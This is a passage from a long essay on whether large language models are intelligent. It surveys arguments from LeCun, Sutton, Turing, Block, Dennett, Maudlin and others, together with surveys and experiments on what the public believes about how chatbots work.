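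LeCun did not dispute the proof in his post, which NDTV (2026) quoted in full. He objected that there were still no cars that could drive in all conditions without human help (level-5 driving). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

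He was denying that AI is superintelligent, which is a weaker claim than denying that it is intelligent, and he did not say in the post what it lacks. In April 2024, Hindustan Times quoted him in *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* as saying that LLMs lacked four things: reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. He used the driving example then too, and he called LLMs a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence unless their architecture changed. He also expected machines to surpass people eventually, so he thinks engineers can supply whatever is missing. After the Riemann proof it is hard to claim that LLMs lack reasoning, and in his 2026 post he relies only on the physical world.

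One user replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training, which is about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. That narrows the gap, but a billion hours is still 10,000 times as many. However, a system with a billion hours of data may not need them all. Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry passengers. Level 5 is also a stricter standard than the teenager has met, since few new drivers could cope with every road in all weather.

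Alexandr Wang, Meta's current AI chief, drew the opposite lesson from the proof. Hindustan Times, in *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026), quoted him as saying that models had needed specialist knowledge, context and know-how to succeed in other fields, but that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". On that view, a model that cannot drive is like a brilliant mathematician who has never sat in a car. LeCun has a good answer, that the mathematician would learn to drive in 20 hours. They disagree about whether learning quickly from little experience is part of intelligence or only a convenient way of acquiring skills.

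Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he thinks is close to the central problem. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He said that current models resemble the first student, and that the second will probably have the better career. Asked what the second student had, Sutskever called it the "it" factor. He considered whether emotions might contribute, citing a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and, though still articulate, took hours to choose a pair of socks. Emotions might give a learner a running estimate of whether things are going well, so that it need not wait for the final result. But he thought a machine could learn the same things more slowly without such an estimate, so this would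 not fully explain "it".

No discovery about the learned mechanism would remove the measured difference in how much experience people and models need, but it could change whether a model's slow learning is a reason to think it ends up with a poor understanding. Researchers might find that long training had produced thousands of special cases, as Sutskever's comparison suggests, or a general method that had merely taken a long time to develop.

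### Theories of what thought requires

In September 2025, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. He endorsed the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that LLMs have the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because predicting a token doesn't influence which token comes.

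Sutton also argues that an LLM never has a standard for what was the right thing to say, because it learns from examples of what people said in a given situation. An animal does something, sees what happens and can find out that it was wrong. In his view, an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and it will not change if events turn out unexpectedly.

Patel brought up models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. Sutton conceded that these could have a goal, finding the proof, but said mathematics was closer to ordinary planning than to learning about the world. The concession is a large one, because the verifiers that the K2 Team used to train its models for search and tool use supply the standard of right and wrong that Sutton asked for. His objection therefore applies best to models that have only been pre-trained. He has a stronger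 case about what happens after training, because a model's parameters normally do not change with experience once people start using it.

Sutton also said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because he sees language as only a thin layer on top. The Riemann proof does not refute this, because he had already made an exception for mathematics, but it shows how much a system can achieve without being able to do what squirrels do.

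A theory like Sutton's would be easier to test if researchers understood the models, because they could look for goals and for predictions about consequences. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a different missing ingredient. He started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A computer working from those axioms can't prove the statement, but Penrose held that mathematicians can see that it is true, so their minds must do something that no computer does. He suggested that this ability came from quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside nerve cells. The usual reply is that the statement is guaranteed to be true only if the axioms are consistent, and mathematicians can't prove that their own reasoning is consistent either. Understanding an LLM completely would not affect Penrose's argument,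 because he assumes that the machine is carrying out an ordinary computation.

### Looking inside and seeing only arithmetic

Some people cannot see how multiplying and adding numbers could amount to thinking, even though they have no particular failure or theory in mind. Research on how people classify things suggests how this difficulty turns into a belief that something is missing.

In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed that people treat many categories as if their members shared a hidden essence that makes them what they are. They called this psychological essentialism. It describes how people think and does not imply that the essences are real. People can believe that a category has an essence without knowing what the essence is. Medin and Ortony therefore described a mental "placeholder" for the essence, which may contain only the belief that there is one.

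Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered until it looked and smelled like a skunk. By the age of about nine, most said it was still a raccoon. But they readily agreed that a coffee pot made into a bird feeder was now a bird feeder. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found that even four- and five-year-olds thought a dog would no longer be a dog without its blood and bones, but would still be one without its fur.

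People may think about intelligence as these children thought about raccoons. If so, they see intelligent behaviour as only an outward sign, like a stripe of white fur, and a machine that behaves intelligently may still seem to them the wrong kind of thing underneath. People do not treat every ability this way. Brooks (2002) observed in *Flesh and Machines* that nobody says aeroplanes only simulate flying because they don't flap their wings.

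In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Someone who looks inside an LLM today finds multiplication and addition instead of levers and wheels. Brooks describes a cruder version, in which critics point out that a computer could be built from beer cans standing upright or upside down, and treat the idea of intelligent beer cans as obviously absurd. He objects that these critics ridicule the idea without arguing against it.

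The visitor then concludes that because no intelligence is visible, none is there. This follows only if intelligence would be recognisable among the parts, and the network of nine numbers shows why it might not be. The network computes "exactly one of the two", but nothing in its list of weights and thresholds looks like that rule. If an LLM's parameters would look like arithmetic whether or not the model reasons, seeing arithmetic is no evidence either way. A visitor to an enlarged brain would have the same difficulty recognising intelligence among the neurons.

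Leibniz accepted that consequence. He thought no arrangement of mechanical parts could explain perception, in a body or in a machine, and he looked for it in simple substances without parts. Perception is closer to conscious experience than to problem-solving, and his argument is stronger when applied to experience. Researchers who completely understood an LLM would see either its reasoning or whatever other process produces its answers, but they might still not know whether it has experiences.

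The essentialist explanation also has limits. The experiments were about things like animals and coffee pots, so applying them to AI is a conjecture. The children were also right about the raccoon, and Weizenbaum's readers were right to revise their opinion of ELIZA once they knew what was inside. Nor does the explanation count against LeCun's or Sutton's arguments, whose merits don't depend on whether people believe in essences.

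### Brooks and "the juice"

Brooks himself believed in a missing ingredient that he could not name. In 2001 he complained that robots and computer simulations of living things never worked as well as biology, although engineers could simulate fluids and nuclear explosions very accurately. He considered four explanations: researchers might have a few parameters wrong, their models might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or they might have overlooked something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined.

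Brooks thought it unlikely that better parameters, such as five layers of artificial neurons instead of the usual three, would be enough, since someone would have stumbled on them by then. He took more seriously the idea that AI needed more computing power. Deep Blue worked in essentially the same way as much weaker chess programs, yet its speed gave Kasparov the impression that it was playing to a plan. Still, Brooks thought it more likely that researchers had overlooked an ingredient.

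Penrose and the philosopher David Chalmers had each proposed what Brooks called "new stuff" to explain consciousness. Chalmers's was a basic property of the universe that physicists had yet to discover. Brooks instead expected new mathematics that would need no new physics. In *Flesh and Machines* he says that he had been calling it "the juice", and admits, "Since I do not know what it is, I cannot talk about it directly". He also admits that he has no data, which was his criticism of Penrose and Chalmers. In *The Deep Question*, a talk for the website Edge, Brooks said that one might be tempted to call the missing thing "an essence of life", but that he meant nothing outside biology or chemistry.

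This is very close to Medin and Ortony's placeholder, but Brooks had a better reason for it than most. He asked readers to imagine a society that had never invented computers, where scientists came across a working one. He suspected that even if they could measure every current in it, they would have to invent the idea of computation before they could explain what it was doing.

Brooks's scientists are in the same position as Leibniz's visitor, but the computer is complete and they lack a concept. "Something is missing" can therefore mean that the machine lacks an ingredient or that the people studying it lack a concept. Brooks meant both, and he assumed that researchers who lacked the concept would leave the ingredient out of whatever they built. That is a fair assumption about a hand-written simulation, like the one without mass, but a much weaker one about deep learning, where training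 can produce a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Brooks wrote in 2001 that no vision system was much good at separating objects from their background, reading facial expressions or recognising objects in general. Networks with many more layers, trained on more data with faster computers, have since learned to do all three, and researchers still don't have a mathematical principle that explains how.

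### Vitalism

Vitalists believed that physics and chemistry could never fully explain living things, and concluded that living things must contain something extra. Critics of the claim that AI lacks something essential often cite vitalism as a warning.

In 1891 the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, though smaller, larva. He could not see how a machine could be cut in half and leave two whole machines, and he came to believe that a non-mechanical agent directed development. As late as 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin said that biologists were again accepting "something beyond mere gravitational, chemical, and physical forces".

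In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) quote Kelvin's remark. They argue that people have often taken things not yet understood to be inherently mysterious, and that such claims have a very poor record. They think intelligence will prove understandable too, partly because it shows regularities. Much the same genes that let human brains make hand axes also let them design nuclear reactors, which suggests a general pattern rather than a separate trick for every task.

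The comparison with vitalism works well against anyone who reasons, as Driesch did, from "I cannot see how a machine could do this" to "no machine could". It works less well against most of the people who now say that LLMs lack something. Everyone agreed that sea urchins were alive and argued about how to explain it, whereas people disagree about whether LLMs have any intelligence to explain. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever also want to build what they think is missing, so they can hardly believe it is beyond science.

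The vitalists were right that the science of their day lacked something essential, though they were wrong about what sort of thing it was. The chemistry of 1891 could not explain Driesch's larvae. Biologists first had to learn that each cell carries a full set of genes and that cells respond to signals from their neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept this account, since they think the science of intelligence is at a similar stage. They allow that ChatGPT might still be hard to understand after decades of study, but they don't think this would show that intelligence in general is hard to understand.

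### "Artificial Addition"

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a parable about the same problem. In it, people can add because evolution gave them the ability, but they have no idea how they do it. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in, such as "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven", but only for numbers from zero to one hundred, so anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. Philosophers say that the machines only simulate addition, and experts think it will take at least a century to build one that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

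Some people propose entering more facts, or having the machine learn them by observing apples or reading the Web. Others want to copy evolution, let arithmetic "emerge" from a complex system, wait for a computer as powerful as the brain, scan a brain neuron by neuron, or train a neural network without understanding what it learns. Pessimists argue that the brain must use quantum physics, that a machine would have only labels, not actual numbers, or that arithmetic is too hard for humans ever to understand.

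The calculators all lack the knowledge that numbers have parts. Anyone who writes numbers in digits can add column by column and carry, using the 100 sums of two single digits. A table for adding numbers from 0 to 100 needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. For numbers of up to 20 digits it would need 10⁴⁰, while the column method needs only the same 100 sums and the rule for carrying. So the pessimists are right that the calculators lack something essential, but they look for it in quantum physics or in meaning, when it is a short procedure.

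Yudkowsky aimed the parable at optimists as much as pessimists. He thought that people who say "It is emergent!" and people who say "It is unknowable!" are both avoiding admitting that they lack an insight somebody could have. He wrote that clever schemes for getting around one's ignorance somehow never work, and that an idea won't work until its inventor knows it will.

The parable has aged badly in that respect, as *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a post by an admirer, concedes. Developers of LLMs had neural networks learn from the Web, in natural language, without knowing how the networks would do it, which is more or less what several of the foolish characters suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares now write that recent progress came from "growing" AIs, not from understanding intelligence.

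The people in the parable are themselves a counterexample, because they can all add even though they evolved, and evolution involves no understanding of arithmetic. General addition does need a procedure that goes beyond a table, and a machine without one will keep failing outside its range. But a machine can have that procedure without anyone understanding it, so an engineer's ignorance of the procedure is weak evidence that a trained network lacks it.

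### When nobody can say what is missing

Optimists sometimes suggest that if critics cannot say what LLMs lack, then probably nothing important is missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher on AI risk who writes as TsviBT, answered them in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) by comparing the argument to reasoning about a bridge. A bridge stays up because engineers designed it to carry the load, not because nobody can think of a reason for it to fall. Similarly, a failure to name a missing idea does not show that no idea is missing.

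Benson-Tilsen replied similarly to people who say that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory or self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. He argued that researchers may produce a version of self-play that works well in board games but falls far short of what children do when they play. At the time, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, and his median estimate was around 2075.

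Benson-Tilsen accepts that some things work without anyone understanding them. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years before they knew about genes. But they started with cattle, which already contained an immense amount of working machinery, and he thinks AI developers have nothing comparable. In the comments below his post, Nick Tarleton objected that developers have the training data, a vast record of human thought. Benson-Tilsen answered that the record contains the products of thinking and very little about how people produce them. He compared using it to discover how minds work to inferring the design of a metal-casting machine from changes in commodity prices, which might be possible in theory but would be a poor method.

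The bridge comparison is a good reply to overconfidence, but it cannot show that anything is missing. People have not yet worked out what happens inside LLMs, but the models' performance in widespread use is some evidence of their abilities, just as heavy traffic crossing a bridge is some evidence of its strength even to those who have never seen the plans. Benson-Tilsen considers this evidence weak. When a person talks sensibly about an area of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person has a feel for the subject and could adapt its ideas to new cases. He argues that this inference fails for LLMs because developers train them on the same short, easily scored tasks that people use to judge understanding. He thinks that when a model succeeds at such a task, people should revise their opinion of the task as well as of the model, as many did with chess after Deep Blue.

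It is unclear what would count as evidence against his view. Commenters pressed him for specific predictions, which he was reluctant to give. He thought that people should be able to say "you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and discuss it from there, much as courts judge a defendant's intentions without a formal test. But courts hear evidence from both sides, and many people who use the same models do not reach that conclusion.

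He eventually offered three tests. An AI would have to produce, on its own, many mathematical concepts as interesting as mathematicians' own, or do insightful science on its own, or match existing LLMs after training on 300 times less data. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a later debate in which he took part, describes the missing ability as gaining ideas "originarily", or roughly at first hand. Under that standard, the Riemann proof should be judged on whether it contains new concepts that mathematicians will want to use elsewhere, and on how many of those concepts came from Claude.

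## The view that behaviour settles it and understanding is not needed

Benson-Tilsen thinks people are too quick to infer understanding from an LLM's good performance. By contrast, the four academics whom Vannacci criticised argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that the best LLMs already have general intelligence, and that people would accept this if they judged machines as they judge each other.

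### The argument in Nature

Nobody examines a colleague's brain before crediting her with intelligence. People go by what she says and how she solves problems, and her intelligence is the best explanation of both. Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post that introduced the article to philosophers, quotes them as writing that with other humans "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". No single test is decisive, in their view, but evidence adds up. If they are right, the opacity of an LLM is no obstacle to calling it intelligent, since brains are opaque too. (Vannacci's reply was that only the brain is a black box.)

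They define general intelligence, roughly, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They base this standard on clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however well it calculates. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, says the definition does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond the human range.

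The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objected that this definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that need intelligence, and that a mere simulation could satisfy it. But Chen and colleagues do not rely much on the wording. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, they say they want to "triangulate" the concept from real and imagined cases, including Einstein, aliens and oracles. This is a sensible approach to a word that nobody has defined well, but it relies on intuitions about cases, and their critics also appeal to a case.

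Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation, at the level of Turing's test. Johnson reports that in March 2025 other researchers at San Diego found that judges in such a test identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues place the leading models of early 2026 in the lower two tiers and point out that few humans reach the highest. The Riemann proof, nine months later, is a candidate for the highest tier.

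They also reply to the objection that LLMs are stochastic parrots, which they take to mean that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Olympiad medals count against that prediction, because the organisers set new problems every year. But a critic such as Bender could drop the prediction and still hold that LLMs only recombine patterns, a claim that no score can refute directly.

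Another objection is that LLMs have no internal model of the physical world. Chen and colleagues answer that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, an LLM has one if it can say what would have happened to ice cream if somebody had unplugged the freezer. Critics usually use the term differently, to mean that some part of the machine represents the freezer. Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, noted that the reply from Chen and colleagues conflicts with John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment and does not address it. In the experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions correctly by following written rules for handling the symbols. Searle concluded that giving the right answers is not the same as understanding.

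Most of their other replies point to someone intelligent who lacks the supposed requirement. Stephen Hawking could hardly move. The Oracle of Delphi, as they imagine it, spoke only when asked a question. People have false memories and state them confidently. A chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is no worse than one who needed a single year, which is also a reply to those who, like LeCun, count slow learning against LLMs. Each example suggests that one feature is unnecessary, but none shows that a system could lack all of them and still be intelligent. As another commenter pointed out, Hawking had a body and goals of his own.

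### Turing's two claims

According to *Turing cycles* (2026), Chen and colleagues think that today's models would have satisfied Turing. In his 1950 paper, Turing answered the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest view, the only way to be sure that a person thinks is to be that person. People adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it endlessly. He did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

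Turing compared his test to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. He thought that if a machine kept up answers like these, even Jefferson would stop comparing it to a recording of somebody reading a sonnet.

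Later in the paper, Turing turned from how to judge a machine to how to build one. He suggested starting with a simple program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it, partly with rewards that made it more likely to repeat whatever had come just before them. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary programming, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He did not treat the teacher's ignorance as a defect, because he supposed that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation.

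Turing thought that people could watch a machine without learning how it works. He had put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the reply to a new number. So in his view, a machine's answers could give people good grounds for saying that it thinks without showing them how it does so.

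### Building without understanding

Two well-known slogans express Turing's claim about building. One comes from *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), who took his title from R. B. MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin. MacKenzie observed in 1868 that on Darwin's theory nobody needs to know how to make "a perfect and beautiful machine" for one to be made. Dennett thought this was exactly what Darwin had discovered, since eyes and brains came from a process that understands nothing.

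Dennett saw a parallel in Turing's work. Computers used to be people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that engineers could break the work into mechanical steps that a machine could carry out without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett called what both men had discovered "competence without comprehension" in an essay for The Atlantic, which the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes.

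Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" covers both a maker that understands nothing, such as natural selection, and a product that understands nothing, such as a calculator. AI developers are in something like the position of natural selection, though they understand a good deal more. A sceptic can use the calculator to argue that an LLM is also competent without comprehending anything. But Dennett told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many competences, and that people wrongly regard it as the source of competence. If he is right, it is hard to say what a machine with all the relevant competences would still lack.

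Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim specifically about modern AI in "Grown, Not Crafted", the second chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, explains that AIs run as code on computers but violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. Engineers design the training process, and the learned mechanism grows from it. They intend this as a warning, and Lawfare describes it as one of the core sources of danger in their argument.

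Neither slogan gives a way to tell whether a grown machine is intelligent. Someone could accept that developers might grow an intelligent machine without understanding it, and still insist on examining the mechanism before believing that they had. Another person could accept a purely behavioural test but expect no machine to pass it until engineers understood intelligence, a view in the spirit of Yudkowsky's 2007 parable about addition. The slogans do undermine the argument that a model isn't intelligent because its developers don't understand it.

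### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a recording that no question would expose, unlike the kind Turing's examiner could detect by asking a question. Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He had made this definition as strong as he could, so that it does not depend on how gullible a judge is and includes people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid, since they still have the capacity.

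Block's machine looks up its replies in a stored list of conversations. There are only so many words, so the number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list on tape. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence it exhibits is that of the programmers.

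No one could build it. Suppose that a conversation is only 100 words long and that the speakers choose from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that stored one string on each atom would need 10³²⁰ universes to hold all 10⁴⁰⁰ strings. Most of the strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be 10²⁰⁰ to store. Block considered a larger figure, 10¹⁵⁰⁰, for an hour of conversation containing 100 sentences, each with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities. He suggested that the programmers could reduce the number of strings by using Basic English, which has 850 words. That would reduce 10⁴⁰⁰ to about 10²⁹³.

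No real system works this way. DeepSeek's larger model has about 10¹² parameters, too few to hold a separate reply for each of 10²⁰⁰ conversations. Any machine of practical size that responds sensibly to whatever people type must produce many of its replies from something far more compact than a list.

The definition fails even if the table is too large to build, because Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is and needed only a possible counterexample. A definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. Dennett, who responded to an early version of the argument in 1978, proposed adding a condition: the machine must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that adding this condition concedes his point, because the definition then includes a requirement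 about what happens inside the machine.

Block's conclusion is fairly modest, since he ruled out only certain kinds of process, above all a very simple search through an enormous memory. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent just because they processed information differently from people. He said that a machine's intelligence could be its own if engineers gave it ways of learning and solving problems. He admitted that he could not say much about what an intelligent process needs.

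The lookup table is also a weak objection to what Chen and colleagues argue. In a passage that Feser quotes, they call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". Philosophers often use "functional" for the roles that a system's internal states play, as well as for its outputs, so Chen and colleagues could agree that a lookup table lacks the property. They also infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, and the best explanation does not have to be the only imaginable one. We make the same inference when we judge from a friend's behaviour that she is intelligent, even though we can imagine a lookup table behaving as she does.

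### Maudlin's objection

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the lookup table in the Daily Nous discussion, along with an objection that does apply to real machines. Chen and colleagues consider it anthropocentric bias to demand more of a machine than of a person. Maudlin replied that it is ordinary good reasoning, because an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how something was made.

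Maudlin argued that people start from their own case and credit others with intelligence when they have reason to think the others are doing something similar, not merely producing the same outputs. In his view, it matters that another person is using a normal human brain and isn't getting the answers from a phone, and that an LLM never grew up or went to school. He would find the inference to intelligence more plausible for a silicon-based alien that behaved in the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built by engineers.

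He compared this to buying fruit. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that many people have spent a long time making imitation fruit. As a made-up example, if one apple in 10,000 is a perfect wax copy, the odds that a given apple is real are 9,999 to 1. If half are copies, the odds are even, although the apple looks the same.

Maudlin is right that a system's origins are evidence about whether it is intelligent, and the most relevant fact about an LLM's origins is that it was trained on human writing. But a shopper who suspects that an apple is wax can bite it. Suspicion about an LLM is likewise a reason to test it harder, and the harder tests can still be tests of behaviour, such as problems that nobody has solved before. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him by themselves, he said no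 and cited the lookup table. The table shows that good output does not guarantee intelligence, but good output can still be very strong evidence of it. Maudlin also said that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent.

He referred to what people know about how a computer "came about and works". People know a great deal about how an LLM came about but much less about how it works. Block would say that only the workings matter in the end, since he thought his string-searching machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. On that view, an LLM's history matters only as a clue to its learned mechanism, and direct evidence about the mechanism would be better.

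Feser rejects weighing evidence at all. Nobody investigates whether the stage magicians Penn and Teller are doing real magic, he says, because everyone knows their methods can only simulate it. He thinks the same is true of AI, because algorithms respond to the physical properties of words and not to their meanings. This is a stronger version of Vannacci's argument and has the same weakness, since what people know about AI is mostly how it is trained. Nerve cells also respond to physical signals, so Feser needs a further reason for thinking that people, unlike machines, can grasp meanings.

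### What remains of the comparison with brains

Judging people and models by the same tests makes sense only if success means the same thing for both. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out why it might not. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can detect the mistake with a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest sufficient set of questions a keystone. If S is a keystone and f* is the correct interpretation of the concept, then for any interpretation f that a human might have,

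if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

This guarantee covers only human interpretations of the concept. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way humans don't might answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions about it wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example, and more than a quarter of the time when asked to judge whether an example fitted the concept. Guessing on the judging task would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

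Those models are out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the point about exams still holds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. An examiner therefore has less reason to assume that a model with one skill also has the skills that usually accompany it in people. Turing's oral examination exists because people, too, can recite what they do not understand. An examiner can guard against this by asking for applications as well as definitions and by covering a wide range of subjects, and has to do more of both with a machine.

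The comparison with brains shows that opacity does not prevent us from recognising intelligence, but it does not show that the same behaviour is equally strong evidence in a person and an LLM. People know from their own case that a human can be intelligent, and they have good reason to think that other people are built like them. They lack that reason with an LLM, and they know that it learned from human text. They therefore need more evidence than a pleasant conversation to judge an LLM intelligent. They have more, because Chen and colleagues are right that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs now provide.

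People also avoid looking inside each other's heads mainly because it is difficult and unnecessary. When they can find out how someone produced an answer, they take that into account. Block describes a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovered his method would stop regarding the games as evidence of his intelligence, even though the moves were just as good. An LLM's developers can read every number in it, so if they can learn what the numbers do, they have no reason to rely on its behaviour alone.

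## How not knowing the mechanism affects what the public believes

Most people who wonder whether AI is intelligent will never study how an LLM works. Turing and Weizenbaum both thought that a machine seems less intelligent once somebody has explained it. If they were right, explaining an LLM should lower mind attribution, the belief that a system has mental capacities such as understanding, intention or feeling. People who don't know how LLMs work should therefore attribute more of a mind to them, though they might instead feel that an essential ingredient is missing.

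Psychologists have partly tested whether not knowing how AI works affects what the public believes about it. In the most direct experiment, a short explanation of LLMs had no detectable effect on how much people attributed minds to them. There is better evidence that people see minds in things that behave unpredictably, but a thing can be predictable even if nobody knows its mechanism. Many people also don't find chatbots mysterious, because they think they know how chatbots work.

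### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. They published the data, which Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, then analysed. One question was about what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
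| It guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

These shares add up to 100%, so they do not show how many people held a firm belief and how many guessed. Random guessing would give each answer 25%. With a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, random guessing could explain the 28% for word prediction, but not the 45% for a database. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% a database.

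A person who wrongly believes that a chatbot looks up its answers can explain those answers without supposing that it has a mind, unlike someone who has no explanation of how it works. The chatbot they imagine is much like Block's machine, and they would have good reason to deny that it is intelligent. Some of the public's doubt about whether AI is intelligent may therefore come from sound reasoning based on a false belief.

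The LLM that writes a chatbot's answers has no database of answers inside it, but the belief that it does has some basis in experience. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information (Pew Research Center, 2026), and many chatbots search the web before they answer.

Even the answer Mishra counts as correct leaves out the learned mechanism. Nobody has a full description of that mechanism, so the pollsters could not have offered one as an option.

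Only 39% of people correctly answered that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers had written down rules, which is how ELIZA worked, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half knew that AI systems can make things up. Chatbot users were no more likely to know this than people who never used chatbots (49% against 52%), so using a chatbot seems to teach people little about how it works.

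Few users seem to see a chatbot as a creature with feelings. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American LLM users, and 11% said that the model seemed to express sadness, which is a weaker claim than saying it was sad.

### An experiment on explaining LLMs

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining LLMs changes how much of a mind people think LLMs have. (This is Allison Chen of Princeton University, not the Chen who argued in Nature that LLMs already have human-level intelligence.) In November 2024 the researchers recruited 470 American adults with no special knowledge of computing and randomly assigned them to watch either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long.

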